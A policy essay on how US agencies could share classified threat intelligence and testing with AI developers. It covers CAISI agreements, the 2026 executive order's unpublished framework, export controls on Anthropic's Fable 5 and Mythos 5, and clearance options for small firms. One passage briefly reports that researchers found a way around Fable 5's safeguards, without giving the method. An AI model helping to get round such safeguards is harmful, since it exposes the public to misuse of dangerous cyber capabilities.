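AI developers may need the government's help even if they never sell to it. Foreign governments have good reason to steal advanced AI models, and much of what US agencies know about such attempts is classified. Agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that would help in testing whether a model is dangerous. Under a cooperation program, agencies would share some of this information with developers, but would have to decide which ones to admit.

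### What a developer could gain

Model weights are probably the most dangerous thing a thief could take from an AI developer. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation.

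The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies against both kinds of theft. Agencies may share threat intelligence, work with developers to stage mock attacks on AI systems, and help vet staff. They may also help secure data centers and support security research that companies can't do alone.

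Classified cooperation can give AI developers information and expertise they may lack. An agency might warn a developer that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit one of its engineers, which the developer would struggle to discover by itself. Government scientists could also use a classified test to check whether a model's advice about a biological weapon would work. The developer may not know enough to write that test or recognize a correct answer.

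### Separating public protection from commercial advantage

Officials can ask whether a benefit would lose its value if a developer's rival received it too. A briefing on what the military plans to buy, for example, is worth most to a developer when its competitors don't get one, while a warning about a hacking method protects the public best when every developer at risk hears it.

| Benefit | If rivals receive it too | Who should receive it |
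|---|---|---|
| Warning about theft or espionage | The public is safer | Every developer whose model could do serious harm if stolen |
| Help guarding model weights | The public is safer | The same developers, starting with the least protected |
| Results of a classified test | Each developer can fix its own model | The developer of the tested model, with no right to advertise the result |
| Early notice of the government's safety thresholds | Everyone can plan | All developers at once |
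| Briefings on military needs and purchasing plans | The first recipient loses its lead | All potential bidders on equal terms |

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies combined briefings on missions and threats with the department's plans for adopting AI. A new program should separate the briefings from the adoption plans. Otherwise, a developer that needs only protection has to compete to become one of the military's favored suppliers.

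Protection also shouldn't depend on a developer's standing with the administration. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence. These exceptions are sensible, but an official has to approve each one and report it to the White House. A dispute with the Pentagon doesn't make a developer less of a target for foreign spies, so agencies should be able to keep warning it without special permission.

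### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, announced agreements on May 5, 2026, to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements build on earlier partnerships that the government had renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

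Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers find capabilities that the usual safeguards would hide. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

The count of evaluations doesn't show how many led a developer to fix something. NIST also announced no criteria another developer could meet to get an agreement. For a small company, published criteria might be more useful than a promise that the government is open to new partners.

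### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, gave the intelligence agencies a larger role by having the NSA director decide which models the order covers, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. As Hickok notes, this put the review in the security establishment instead of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office that had run the government's evaluations. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than CAISI does, but it can explain less of its reasoning to a developer without clearances.

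The voluntary framework described in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets a developer give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. The developer can also ask whether a model it is still building would be covered, and help the government choose the "trusted partners" that also get early access. An earlier draft set the government's access period at 90 days.

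White House staff went over the finished framework with invited companies on August 4 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it and limited access for employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. A month's wait could be hard on a startup with only one model to sell, while a larger company can keep selling its older ones.

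The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers avoid some work, but Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Leaving out open models also makes little sense for safety. They don't need protection from theft after release, but testing them beforehand matters more than it does for closed models, because their developers can't recall them.

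Much of the framework was still secret in the fall. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, lists uncertainties about which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer that takes part may still share models with foreign governments. The public also doesn't know who the trusted partners are. These partners could gain a commercial lead of their own, since a security company with early access to a powerful model can improve its products before its competitors see the model.

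The government may be hiding less than critics fear. A Semafor columnist argued that its methods were too undeveloped for there to be much to conceal. But a developer outside the meeting still can't prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish who may apply, how long a review takes and how to challenge a mistake.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

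Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without using the voluntary framework. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

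Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the method unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, and that a senior official blamed the export controls on the company's response. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had first asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes, without giving details.

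Anthropic's tests contradict the more alarming description. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the one working attack. This account is more specific than the government's, although Anthropic had a product to defend. The company trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often.

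The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the commerce secretary's conditions, as seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The secretary could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so.

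Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, technical staff to work with the testers, and a significant amount of computing power. A 60-person company could offer early access, but it would struggle to provide the staff and computing power. If officials come to expect such contributions, cooperation will favor large developers even without a formal size requirement.

### The argument that cooperation now works as licensing

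Conner's Lawfare article calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, an argument Conner had made in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The June order states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing. But the government then forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI got approval for a broad release in July. Conner argues that the steps together create a licensing system, though no single one does.

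The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June. Just Security published a legal argument that the order itself should not be taken as a license, because a formal permit system would need authority from Congress or an existing law, and the order cites none. That limits what officials can do under the order, but the Commerce Department still had export controls available.

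The licensing argument fits the experience of Anthropic and OpenAI well, but two cases can't show how officials would treat every developer. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries more that officials could secretly delay one company's model and approve a competitor's. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

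Cooperation doesn't guarantee a smooth release. Anthropic worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still had to withdraw the model. But a developer with regular contact has a chance to learn what officials want and to correct their mistakes. If the government effectively decides when models can go on sale, a developer excluded from cooperation can lose business as well as protection.

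### When the sponsor sells a competing model

Under the facility-clearance rule, a developer would still need a sponsor to join any program that shares classified information with companies. According to the eCFR, the sponsor can act during an "agreement" as well as a contract. A developer with nothing to sell to the government might therefore qualify through a testing or security agreement, if it needs classified access to take part and the agency is willing to sponsor it.

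If no agency will sponsor the developer, it has to ask a cleared company to do so. Many of the cleared companies that understand its work best will be competitors, such as Google or Microsoft. A prime contractor may want a newcomer's product for its own contract, but an AI company has little reason to sponsor a direct rival.

Large developers have mixed interests, though. Thieves who steal a small developer's model could use it to attack other companies, and the government might respond with stricter rules for the whole industry. Large developers may therefore be happy for small ones to receive warnings but prefer to keep them out of the meetings where officials discuss standards and future needs.

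Participants can also affect one another's standing. Amazon sells its own AI models and hosts Anthropic's, and a report by Amazon researchers led to the controls on Fable 5. There is no sign that Amazon acted improperly, and companies should report flaws in each other's products. But officials should check such reports independently and give the accused developer the evidence before acting.

The agency that runs the program should sponsor every developer whose model passes a published danger threshold. Existing members should have no vote on who joins. Sponsorship would take government staff time, but only developers of highly capable models would qualify, so the number of clearances should stay manageable.

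### Five ways to admit more developers

| Option | What it can provide | Need for a sponsor or clearance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing individuals | Classified briefings for a few employees | Personal clearances and a special program | They may not be able to tell their colleagues what they learned |
| Limited clearance | One agency's information for a narrow purpose | An agency sponsor | Other agencies can't rely on it |
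| Government-run test site | Classified tests of the developer's model | None for a developer that only hands over the model | The developer may not learn why its model failed |
| Unclassified summaries | Instructions for stopping a threat | None | Officials may remove the useful details |
| Homeland Security program | Classified cyber warnings | Clearances that Homeland Security decides | Limited to certain sectors and to cybersecurity |

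Ordinarily, individuals can be cleared only if their company has a clearance too. A program to clear a few individuals therefore needs its own exception, like the Defense Department's little-known Enhanced Security Program. Even then, a security chief might learn in a secret briefing that attackers are exploiting a certain server. If the engineers who run the server have no clearances, the chief may be unable to explain why they must replace it that night.

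A limited clearance suits a single urgent problem. But if the NSA sponsors a developer to discuss one cyber threat, the Energy Department can't use the same clearance to discuss nuclear risks. The regulation also has a separate kind of limited clearance for companies that haven't dealt with their foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI).

A test site avoids most of these problems, because the classified material stays with government staff. The White House memorandum called for a plan that should include an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. A small developer could bring its model to the range and get a result without a facility clearance. The site would need excellent security, since it would hold copies of many developers' weights. Testers should also explain each failure in terms the developer can act on. For example, engineers would have a better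 idea where to look if they were told that the model gives too much detail about attacks on industrial controls, rather than only that it failed.

Unclassified summaries reach the most companies at the lowest cost. An agency can tell developers to update a program by Friday, or to block logins from certain addresses, without revealing how it learned of the threat. The June order also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. If the clearinghouse works, it could protect developers that never join the framework.

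### The Homeland Security program for critical infrastructure

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a program for sharing classified cyber threat information with companies that run critical infrastructure. Under 32 CFR 117.22, *DHS CCIPP*, DHS decides who can hold a personal clearance and manages what it shares with participants. This section overrides the ordinary clearance rule where the two differ.

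DHS also takes on duties similar to those of a facility security officer, and participants must cooperate with its officials. This could help small firms considerably, since few startups have an employee who already knows the job.

Under the program, DHS may share information only with "certain private sectors or non-federal partners", and it coordinates with other agencies that have an interest in the company. Power companies are an obvious fit. An AI developer could reasonably argue for admission because the government has long treated information technology as critical infrastructure, but DHS would have to accept that argument. The program's purpose is also limited to cybersecurity, so it suits warnings about stolen model weights much better than tests of whether a model can help design a biological weapon.

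The regulation gives DHS authority but does not show that the program prevents attacks. A useful evaluation would count how many participants received a warning before attackers reached them, and how many could act on it. DHS could compare them with similar companies that received only unclassified alerts. If both groups fixed the same flaws equally fast, the classified program would be adding little. Officials should have this comparison before extending the program to AI developers.

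### A small developer with a foreign investor

A hypothetical US developer has 60 employees, some of them foreign nationals. A foreign venture fund owns 15 percent of the company and has a board seat. The developer has no classified contract, but its new model can find and exploit software flaws about as well as the best models. An agency learns from a secret source that a foreign intelligence service is breaking into AI developers through a remote-access tool that this company uses.

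| Option | What the developer could receive | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Full facility clearance | The classified details it needs to know | Probably too late, since FOCI approval alone can take most of a year |
| Clearing individuals | A briefing for the founder and security chief, if a program accepts them | Months, unless they already hold clearances |
| Limited clearance | The sponsoring agency's details about this threat | Sooner, if the agency accepts the risk of the investor's influence |
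| Government-run test site | A test of the model's cyber abilities, but no warning about the break-ins | Before release, if the site has room |
| Unclassified summary | An instruction to disable or update the tool | Possibly within hours |
| Homeland Security program | The classified warning, if DHS admits the company | Months for a new participant |

The agency should send the summary at once. It should also offer a test before release and sponsor a limited clearance if the developer needs to know more to protect itself. The developer can seek a full clearance at the same time, but the government shouldn't delay urgent help until that clearance is granted. None of this entitles the developer to briefings on what the military plans to buy.

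The investor makes a leak more likely, so the agency has to weigh that risk against the risk of giving no warning. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of being stolen without a warning, and a theft would cause $2 billion of harm. Suppose also that a leak would cost the government $1 billion by exposing its source. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Choice | Chance of theft | Expected theft loss avoided | Chance of a leak | Expected leak loss | Net benefit |
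|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10% | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Vague summary | 8% | $40 million | 1% | $10 million | $30 million |
| Specific summary | 5% | $100 million | 2% | $20 million | $80 million |
| Full classified briefing | 4% | $120 million | 5% | $50 million | $70 million |

Here the specific summary is the best choice, although the full briefing prevents more thefts. If the investor has ties to the intelligence service behind the attacks, the chance that a full briefing leaks might rise to 20 percent. The expected loss from a leak would then be $200 million, and the agency would do better to say nothing than to give the full briefing. The specific summary would probably still be worth sending, because the investor would learn little from an instruction to update a common tool. The developer could also agree in writing to keep the fund's board member out of security discussions.

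Saying nothing makes sense only when the source is extraordinarily valuable. With these figures, sharing the specific summary would do more harm than good only if a leak cost more than $5 billion. Even then, the agency could protect the developer without telling it anything secret by quietly asking the maker of the remote-access tool to fix the flaw for all customers.
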